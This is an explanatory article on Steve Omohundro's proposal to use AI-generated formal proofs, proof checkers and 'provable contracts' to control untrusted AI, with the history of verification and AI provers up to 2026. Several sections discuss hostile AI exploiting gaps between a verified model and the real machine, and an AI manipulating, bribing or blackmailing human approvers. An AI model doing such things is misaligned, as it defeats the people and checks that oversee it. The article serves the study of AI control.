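# Steve Omohundro on AI theorem provers and formal verification as a safety tool

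## Proving software correct before AI provers, 1949 to 2022

Steve Omohundro is an American computer scientist who works on AI safety. He argues that AI systems will soon write mathematical proofs that software and hardware behave as required, fast enough to cover the systems a society depends on. He also argues that no weaker safeguard will protect against hostile AI. He and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made the case at length in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023).

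The claim relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists have known the basic method since 1949, but they have never used it for most software, largely because the proofs took too much skilled labour.

### What a proof about a program is

A sorting function takes a list of numbers and returns them in order. Before anyone can prove that a function sorts, someone has to write down exactly what sorting means. That precise statement is the specification. In Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs, it can look like this:

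```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

The function `f` sorts if, for every list `xs`, its output is in order (no item is larger than any item after it) and is a rearrangement of `xs` (the same numbers, each appearing as many times as before).

Suppose the programmer remembers the order condition and forgets the rearrangement condition. Then the following function passes:

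```lean
def emptySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items out of order, so the proof takes one step. Lean accepts it even though the function is useless, because the proof only has to show that the function meets its specification. With the rearrangement condition restored, no proof exists, because an empty list is not a rearrangement of 3, 1, 2. A weaker condition could still miss subtler errors. For example, if the specification only requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, regardless of how often each appears, a function that drops duplicates would satisfy it.

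Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Metamath are proof assistants, software in which people write proofs and a machine checks them. Lean users seldom spell out every logical step. They issue commands called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with simpler ones, until none remain. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) gives a small example, a proof that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for every natural number k. The tactic `induction k` leaves two goals, which together cover every k. The first, where k = 0, is just the assumption that n ≤ m. The second, the step from k to k + 1, reduces to the case for k once the user cites a library fact about adding one to both sides.

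Tactics are complicated programs, and some of them produce faulty proofs. This does little harm, because their output goes to the proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The checker can be small because it doesn't have to find proofs, only compare each step with a short list of permitted rules. Metamath has a single rule, substitution, and *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) puts the size of a Metamath verifier at several hundred lines of code. The checker applies the same test whether a professor, a tactic or an untrustworthy AI found the proof, and much of Omohundro's later reasoning depends on that.

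Anyone relying on a proof must still trust four things: the checker, the specification, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the hardware that runs them. The checker is probably the least worrying. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, advises anyone nervous about the proof to be nervous about its assumptions instead.

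A tester, by contrast, runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. There are 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of even these short lists, while a proof by induction covers lists of every length. But tests also exercise the real compiler and chip, which a proof about source code assumes work correctly, so careful engineers want both tests and proofs.

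### From Turing's routine to the 1979 attack

Alan Turing presented one of the first program proofs on 24 June 1949, at the Cambridge conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. The printed paper, "Checking a large routine", contained several transcription errors, and a corrected version did not appear until 1984. Wiedijk's *A large routine* describes the paper as a three-page proof that a program correctly computes the factorial n! by repeated addition.

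Turing's method is still in use. Filliâtre redid the proof in a modern verification tool in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*. In the outer loop, a counter r climbs from 0 to n while a variable u holds the running result. Every pass preserves two facts, that u = r! and that r lies between 0 and n. Such facts are called invariants. When the loop stops, r = n, so u = n!. The loop must stop because n − r shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. In 1969 Tony Hoare developed a logic for arguments of this kind.

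Thirty years after Turing's talk, program verification had advocates but few results, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked it in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Their main argument was that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere, exposing errors along the way, and not because someone has written out a long chain of formal logic. Program proofs, they argued, cannot get this scrutiny because they are long, shallow and dull, so nobody reads them.

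The paper's other objections have aged better. Requirements start out informal, so turning them into a formal specification is an informal step that no proof can cover. Real specifications are also enormous. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Real programs change all the time, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect a proof to survive a change to a single line. They thought fully automated verifiers were "out of the question". Even if one existed, they argued, a programmer who fed it 300 lines of code and got back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED" would still not know how the program behaved outside the limits its specification assumed.

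Some readers welcomed the paper. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a computing manager at a services company, thanked the journal for explaining why he need not look for correctness proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote in, but he was less pleased. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he credits the paper with excellent observations but objects to the choice it offered between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it.

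It is hard to say how much damage the paper did. The blog Computational Complexity (2021), reporting on a debate about the paper, includes the claim that funding for verification fell and that students were advised to avoid the field, but it gives no figures. Verification took so much labour that most companies would have avoided it anyway.

Hardware designers did adopt formal verification. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) looks back at the 1979 paper and quotes the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis, who grants that verification is now widely used for hardware designs. Tegmark and Omohundro date routine checking of chip designs to about 2000. Chips suit the method because a circuit block has a fixed number of bits, so engineers can express many questions about it in simple true-or-false logic and let a solver search for the proof without human guidance. Manufacturers also cannot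 patch a flaw in silicon after shipping it, so catching errors beforehand is valuable. General software has loops, pointers and memory that grows, and proofs about it still needed people to guide them.

### What seL4 cost

A 1979 paper argued that it was basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work. On 29 July 2009, a group in Sydney completed a proof for one such system, a kernel called seL4, according to the project's own history. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so any bug in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers cut it down to essentials such as memory protection, message passing and access control.

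The proof, written in Isabelle, connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, an executable specification of how it does it, and the C code itself. For scheduling, the abstract specification lets any ready thread run, while the executable one fixes a priority order. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) shows that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one allows. The code can therefore do nothing that the abstract specification forbids. Given the proof's assumptions, it cannot crash, loop forever or suffer a buffer overflow, whatever a malicious program sends it.

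Their figures for the work were these:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | 600 lines |
| Isabelle proof script | about 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | about 9 person-years |

That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and five years of proving for each year of building, or nine years if the tools are included. The research group, Trustworthy Systems, estimates that the printed proof would make a stack half a metre high.

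The method was cheap for customers who already needed the highest assurance, but far too expensive for everyone else. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) put the cost of the whole effort at $362 per line of code and estimated that a second, similar kernel would cost $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for one of the stricter conventional security certifications, which gives less assurance, was $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper gave this figure as $10,000, a typo that the 2014 paper corrects.)

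Student projects and an early port to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, though plenty of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

De Millo and colleagues were partly right about change. Updating the proof for a simple new system call took less than a person-week. But one feature that touched under 5% of the code broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Their point about readers was weaker. Hardly anyone will ever read 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and nobody has to, since a machine checks them. But people do have to read the specification, and there the old objection stands. "seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" (2009) concedes that a cynic might say the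 proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. It answers that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the code, in the same notation, and easier to reason about.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware were all correct. By 2014 the team had also verified the compiled binary, so the proof no longer relied on the compiler for the configurations covered. It still relies on assumptions about devices that write directly to memory, and it assumes there are no timing leaks, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) describes the proofs about timing as still in progress, and adds that the team has not proved quite what a developer would expect from reading seL4's reference manual. The kernel has fewer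 than 10,000 lines of code, and people are still working on its specification 17 years after the 2009 proof.

### The first neural provers

If labour was the obstacle to proving software correct, a machine that wrote the proofs would remove it. In 2023, Omohundro cited two results on Metamath, whose main library holds about 38,000 proofs in pure mathematics, as evidence that such machines were coming.

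Polu and Sutskever, at OpenAI, built the earlier system, GPT-f. Their example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath shows why a language model helps. The prover can use the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but it has to supply the third, here 4 + 1. Mechanical search is bad at inventing such terms, and a language model can suggest some. GPT-f proposes 32 possible steps for a goal, a checker rejects the invalid ones, and the search continues from the goals that remain.

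GPT-f also learned to estimate whether a goal could be proved, and used the estimate to choose which goal to work on next. HyperTree Proof Search, from a group at Meta, guides its search in a similar way. One part of the model proposes tactics, and another part, the critic, estimates the chance that a goal is provable. Because a tactic may leave several subgoals and the prover needs all of them, the value of a goal g under a given tactic is the product of the values of its subgoals c:

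$$v(g) = \prod_{c} v(c)$$

Two subgoals scored at 0.9 and 0.1 therefore give 0.09, and the search moves to other branches instead of spending effort on the easier subgoal of a branch that is unlikely to succeed. Both systems also trained on the results of their own searches, including failed ones. GPT-f did this in two separate rounds, while the Meta system did it continuously.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that GPT-f proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems and HyperTree Proof Search 82.6%. Both numbers appear in the original papers, but they measure different things, and neither is a share of the whole library. To test GPT-f, Polu and Sutskever set aside two random samples of about 1,000 theorems each, a validation set for development and a test set for one final measurement. With 32 attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.50% of the validation set and 56.22% of the test set. These results are close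 enough that 56.5% is a fair summary. The previous best system proved 21.16%.

The 82.6% is the share of validation theorems that the Meta system proved at least once during training, while it was practising on those same statements. It never saw the human proofs of them, but it had many tries and learned from each. Lample and colleagues report that it proved 72.4% of test theorems it had not practised on, with 32 attempts at each. The fair comparison is therefore a rise from about 56% to about 72% in under two years, which is still fast. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe the 82.6% as achieved "with no human input whatsoever", but that is true only of the search itself, because both models had first trained on tens of thousands of human-written proofs.

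Metamath was also the easier test. On miniF2F, a collection of competition-style problems, the Meta system proved 41% of the test problems in Lean, with 64 attempts at each. Neither group tested its prover on software.

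## Omohundro's argument, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Omohundro gave a short talk at a conference at MIT. Existing methods for training AI to behave well are too "soft" to guarantee safety, Omohundro (2023) argued, and mathematical proof can supply "hard" guarantees. The paper with Tegmark followed in September. Its argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Hostile AI will become capable enough to find and exploit any flaw in the systems people depend on.
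2. No intelligence, however great, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.
3. Proofs are hard to find but cheap to check.
4. AI is becoming good at finding them.
5. People can therefore get trustworthy software and hardware from AI they do not trust, by accepting only work that comes with a valid proof.

The premise about hostile AI could hold even if the leading companies are careful. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked it within a week, and that anyone can retrain a leaked model for other purposes. Testing is a poor defence against hostile AI because an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tested. In forum comments in 2024, Omohundro granted that tests can estimate how often a program will fail in ordinary use, provided they resemble that use.

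The claim that no intelligence can prove a falsehood is true of a sound proof checker with consistent axioms, but the theorems the checker accepts are about a model of the system. A hostile AI can still look for places where the real machine differs from that model.

People can use proofs they could never follow, because checking a proof takes little computation. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

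### Four steps to proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s. It is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification, so the recipient can check the proof instead of trusting the sender. The early applications covered modest properties, such as never treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to powerful AI itself, and they divide the work into four steps:

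| Step | Who does it in their plan |
|---|---|
| Discover the algorithms and knowledge | AI |
| Write the specification | Humans, with help from AI |
| Write code that meets the specification | AI |
| Prove that the code meets it | AI |

Under the plan, humans also keep control of the proof checker, and AI is not allowed to write it. The 2023 paper described writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps. Machine learning was already better than human programmers at discovering algorithms for tasks such as translation, but those algorithms were encoded in neural networks that nobody could read.

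Nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formal specification, but Tegmark and Omohundro argue that much simpler requirements would already do a lot of good. One example, which they call quite easy to specify, is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They also expect little loss of speed, because an operating system can record which proofs it has checked and skip them next time.

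### Splitting the search

A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The paper's answer is to divide the work. Suppose a proof is 2n bits long and a prover searches blindly. It may have to try 2²ⁿ strings. If the prover knows a useful halfway statement, it can look for an n-bit proof of that statement and then for an n-bit proof that leads from there to the goal. For n = 20, the two approaches cost

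$$2^{20} + 2^{20} = 2{,}097{,}152 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{40} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776.$$

Two separate searches take about 2.1 million attempts, while one joint search takes about 1.1 trillion, or 524,288 times as many.

This calculation assumes that the prover already has the right halfway statement. If it has to guess, each wrong guess can add another 2.1 million attempts, and 524,288 guesses cancel the whole reduction. Just 19 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, can encode that many different statements. A prover that guesses halfway statements blindly therefore gains nothing by splitting. Splitting helps when the prover guesses well, as GPT-f did when it suggested 4 + 1 as the missing term in its proof that 3 + 2 = 5.

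Tegmark and Omohundro argue that programmers have already done much of the splitting. Good programmers divide a large program into small functions and have a reason to think each one works. AI could then build up libraries of functions with their proofs attached. But this works well only if the parts are fairly independent. In seL4 they sometimes weren't, as shown by the feature that required a person-year of proof repairs. The calculation explains well why intermediate statements help, but it can't be used to predict how much work a real proof will take.

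### The argument from the de Bruijn factor

In 2024, in the debate that followed Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro made a separate argument about the effort formal proofs require. He wrote that every decent programmer has an argument in their head for why their code is correct and secure. Formal proofs are about 4 to 10 times as long as informal ones, a ratio called the de Bruijn factor. So if the programmer's argument is right, an AI should need only a small multiple of that effort to turn it into a formal proof. If the programmer has no such argument, Omohundro argued, nobody should deploy the code where it could hurt people.

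Omohundro links to *The De Bruijn Factor*, a short study in which Wiedijk compared three mathematical texts with their formal translations. Wiedijk measured the files before and after compression, which removes the effect of long variable names and blank space.

| Text | Proof assistant | Ratio of file sizes | Ratio after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's book on the basic laws of arithmetic | Automath | 3.9 | 3.7 |
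| Part of a computer science paper on finite topology | Mizar | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 6.7 | 4.1 |

Wiedijk warns that the factor can only be measured objectively when someone translates an existing text. A programmer's unwritten reasoning has no length to multiply by four or ten, and it may be a complete argument or just a feeling that the loop looks right. The computer science paper in the sample skips some proofs with the remark that the facts "are easily derived". A programmer's private reasoning probably skips much more, and filling those gaps may be most of the work.

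People disagree about the number even for written mathematics. In *blow-up factor* (2018), a thread on a mailing list for logicians, Neil Tennant puts it at two or three orders of magnitude, even for the short proof that √2 is irrational. Frédéric Blanqui replies that proof assistants have improved a lot and that the answer depends on what one counts. In *de Bruijn factor of Lean?* (2020), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard similarly explains that a formal proof may come with a lot of supporting library code that appears in no textbook, and that the factor may differ between branches of mathematics.

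seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof to each line of C isn't a de Bruijn factor, because a program is not an argument for its own correctness. But Omohundro's range implies that the informal argument behind seL4's 200,000 lines of proof would run to between 20,000 and 50,000 lines, or roughly two to six times the length of the C code. No programmer had an argument of that size in their head. The formal proof was too large for any one member of the team to keep in mind.

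Larger systems could need disproportionately long proofs. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the formal statement, so doubling the statement would quadruple the proof. For this reason, microkerneldude warns against comparing projects by their ratio of proof to code in *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a post on a blog about seL4. The de Bruijn factor could still be constant, but only if the informal argument also grew with the square of the statement.

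A better argument for Omohundro's position would be that even 23 or 230 lines of proof per line of code may be affordable if AI can write proofs for almost nothing. That depends on how good and how cheap AI provers become, and the de Bruijn factor is little help in predicting either.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem supports

The 2023 paper's title calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human ability in all areas. The argument for "only" starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, that any statement true in all logical models has a proof. According to the paper, because computers have finitely many states, it follows that any safety property without a proof can be violated.

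The theorem alone doesn't establish this. A "model" is any mathematical structure that satisfies a given set of axioms. A statement that cannot be proved from those axioms is false in at least one model, but that model may not be the system of interest. For example, Gödel's later incompleteness theorem shows that some statements are true of the ordinary whole numbers but cannot be proved from the usual axioms.

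For a finite computer, the conclusion that either a proof of safety or a violation must exist still holds, for a simpler reason. A complete description of the machine, including every input it can receive, determines a finite list of the states it can reach from the start. If the list includes an unsafe state, the steps that lead to it are a violation. Otherwise, the list is a proof of safety.

But the proof may be too long to write down. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Engineers who check chips call this the state explosion problem. A clever invariant can replace a list of all the states, as Turing's did for every value of n at once, but a short one may not exist. Even when a computer finds a proof of a finite claim, the proof can be huge. Inria's *Large proofs* discusses a mathematical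 result whose machine-generated certificate was comparable in size to all of Wikipedia.

A failed search for a proof doesn't show whether a system is safe, because the prover may have stopped too early or the only proofs may be too long for anyone to find.

A violation can also exist without being useful to an attacker. The paper gives the example of a requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. If a 256-bit key protects the computer, an intruder could guess the key, so the requirement as worded is false. But guessing it would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the computer is still secure. The argument from completeness does not account for the difficulty of finding a violation.

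Omohundro noted in 2024 that much of cryptography relies on the unproved assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Cryptographers add this assumption as an axiom and use it to prove their systems secure. He accepts this as a model for safety proofs, but wants as few such assumptions as possible, since a false one would invalidate every guarantee that depends on it.

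In the same discussion he complained that people had his claim backwards. He and Tegmark said that if a system guarantees a property, a proof of it exists, and that writing the proof out is worthwhile where practical. They never said that formal methods could deliver any safety property people might want. He added that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. This is a judgement about engineering, and it supports his programme better than Gödel's theorem does.

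### The halting problem

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A similar limit applies to checking whether programs are safe. If someone adds a harmful instruction that runs once a program finishes, a perfect safety checker would have to work out whether the original program finishes, which no checker can always do. Alfonseca and colleagues published a version of this argument in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained".

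Popular summaries took that paper to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risks, observes that this reading would also threaten the well-established field of formal verification.

Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can choose which programs to write. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark want people to design systems so that they can be verified. He gives the example of a program that searches for the solution to a hard puzzle. It may be impossible to predict how long the search will take, but the designer can make the program stop after a fixed time and switch to a safe fallback. The resulting program has a provable time limit.

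The reply is sound. A checker that accepts only programs with proofs will never let through one that violates the specification, but it will also reject some harmless and useful programs because nobody has proved them safe.

### A provable contract as gatekeeper

Tegmark and Omohundro call a rule enforced in this way a provable contract. Provable contracts generalise smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction when its conditions are met. In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes a provable contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and whatever software, hardware or network it acts on.

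Suppose a company wants an untrusted AI to write its sorting function. It starts by putting the specification into the gatekeeper, where the AI can't change it. The Lean specification `Sorts` from the previous section will do. The AI then has to submit a pair:

```lean
structure Submission where
  code  : List Nat → List Nat
  proof : Sorts code
```

The gatekeeper runs the proof checker on the pair, and the company's system installs the function only if the proof is valid. An AI that submits `emptySort`, which always returns an empty list, will fail this check. The gatekeeper must also reject any proof that relies on axioms the AI has added, or the AI could assume what it was supposed to prove.

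Omohundro says the method could extract trusted results from "untrusted AGIs running on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries". But `Sorts` includes no speed requirement, so a function that took a year to sort ten numbers would pass.

The same arrangement can control an AI's actions. Before moving money or operating a machine, the AI submits the proposed action with a proof that it obeys the rules. If the proof is long or contains trade secrets, cryptographic techniques called zero-knowledge proofs can replace it with a short certificate that reveals only that the proof is valid. Omohundro wants humans to define the rules in advance rather than approve each decision, because people are too slow and a capable AI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them.

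Omohundro relies on autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, to write all those rules. He argues that language models can help turn existing manuals and textbooks in engineering and other disciplines into Lean. A proof checker can confirm that the translation is well formed and that later proofs follow from it, but not that it preserves the original meaning, which is the difficulty De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised in 1979.

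### From extracting code to guarding actions

The 2023 plan included gatekeepers, but the paper gave more space to replacing neural networks altogether. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful AI systems, once deployed, would generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. They argued that networks are valuable for their ability to learn, and that once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as well. To get the algorithm out, they suggested asking an AI to write down what it knows as code, or having other AI systems extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which they hoped to automate. Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a blogger's summary of the paper, lists this translation into more transparent software among the plan's basic steps.

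By August 2024 Omohundro was saying that it might not be fruitful to prove limits on the behaviour of complex networks such as transformers, which underlie current language models. He argued that it would be enough to make the AI produce a program or control policy for the task, together with a proof that this product is safe. The 2025 essay centres on gatekeepers. This approach is much easier, since nobody has to understand the network, but it guarantees less, because the network remains opaque and safety depends on guarding every route by which it could do harm.

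Tegmark has kept working on extraction. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), he proposed using neural networks to generate verified code instead of deploying the networks directly. He conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, which would make smarter systems easier to control.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Omohundro and Tegmark, describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The framework allows for quantitative guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. A provable contract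 is a strict case, in which the verifier is a proof checker and anything without a valid proof is blocked.

His own programme would also restrict who may run AI at all. A gatekeeper on a bank's computers cannot stop someone from running a hostile model elsewhere. The 2023 paper therefore proposed worldwide standards under which powerful chips would run only code that carries a proof of compliance. The chips could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea the authors credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could limit an AI project by rationing its tokens, or shut it down by withholding them.

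The 2025 essay pays more attention to models that nobody can withdraw after release. Small models can run on phones and home computers, and by then people had downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times. Omohundro argues that harm generally comes from what a model does in the world rather than from merely running it. Cloud companies, websites and makers of drones and robots could refuse to serve AI systems that lack a reliable record of their origin, even if they can't control every computer.

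In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro also imagine international treaties enforced by secure hardware, and chips that run only AI models with proven constraints. In the discussion below their post, Omohundro suggested that such infrastructure could put absolute limits on the world's total computing power. Proofs could show that a chip obeys such a limit, but governments would still have to make every manufacturer build the limit into its chips. Omohundro had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and said a pause would be great if it were possible. He doubted that one would last, and wanted any extra time to be used to build the pieces that provable safety requires.

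## AI provers from AlphaProof to verified software, 2024 to 2026

When Tegmark and Omohundro published their plan in 2023, the AI provers they cited were mostly finding new proofs of theorems people had already proved. By November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Omohundro's argument also requires AI to prove theorems about programs, and there is less evidence that it can.

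### How AlphaProof works

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean.

GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search had both started from human-written formal proofs, which are scarce. DeepMind instead collected problems, and a network called the formalizer translated about a million of them from ordinary language into Lean. A second network, the solver, then searched for a proof or disproof of each one. The solver combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from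 the ones that succeed. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the solver trained on it, which helped it with harder problems.

Bad translations probably did little harm in training. If the formalizer turned a true statement into a false one, the solver could still learn by disproving it. With software, if a requirement is translated badly, a valid proof shows only that the program meets the wrong requirement.

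AlphaProof kept training during the contest by making up variations of each problem, proving what it could, and learning from those proofs until it could solve the original. The two systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Each problem was worth seven points, so their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

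Omohundro mentioned AlphaProof a few weeks later, in the discussion below his post with Goldhaber. He was answering a complaint that simple methods give uselessly wide limits on what a complicated function can output. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates with ranges instead of numbers. For x − x, with x between 0 and 1, it treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. A prover using algebra can show that the answer is always 0. Omohundro expected systems like AlphaProof to find accurate limits in much harder cases, although DeepMind had tested AlphaProof on contest problems and not on programs.

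### From contest problems to open ones

According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, though people again had to reword the questions for the models. Harmonic released its prover, Aristotle, that October. In January 2026 Aristotle used an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a Lean proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature. The problem's published wording was vague, and an earlier AI proof had settled a version that Erdős may not have intended.

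DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, followed in May. It attempted 353 open Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean and solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Aarhus University reports that a co-author who works there helped choose suitable problems, validated the solutions and co-wrote the versions in ordinary language.

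Without a proof checker, someone has to judge which AI proofs are correct. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind project in which people graded 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". The paper presents a system for autoformalization, which Omohundro hopes to apply to engineering manuals. The system translated the main theorems of two research papers, with their proofs, into about 27,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. Engineering manuals may be even harder to translate, since mathematicians write more precisely than most people.

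In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

But the code often covered less than the paper. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes the blog's count that of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader could have assumed that it did.

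### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, states it like this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

Wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is exactly one half. (The condition that s is not 1 excludes a point where the usual formula breaks down.)

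In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann Hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge released no paper with it because, he explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

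Other people established within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The statement in Mathlib is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
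- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They ran on an exported copy that could not execute any malicious code hidden in the original.

This is very close to what Omohundro proposed. The volunteers didn't have to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, or understand the argument. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a 20,000-line proof that nobody read would be worth little. Mathematicians accepted one 850 times as long because the statement they had to read was short and familiar. Few specifications of real software are short or familiar.

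### How the forecasts turned out

Omohundro made some forecasts himself and repeated others that other people had made. In the 2024 post, Goldhaber and Omohundro also described a hopeful scenario, which they did not offer as a prediction.

| Forecast or scenario | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI proves theorems at the level of human PhDs by about mid-2026 (a view the 2024 post attributes to many researchers) | Came true on time |
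| By about mid-2026, an AI tool may produce verified software to control an industrial process in an afternoon, given the requirements | Benchmarks show AI doing this for small programs |
| In 2025, groups adapt Meta's Llama 4 to write verified replacements for existing code, and software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear" (the hopeful scenario) | Did not happen |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2029 (a hope of Harmonic's that Omohundro passed on) | Came true in November 2026, with Anthropic's model |

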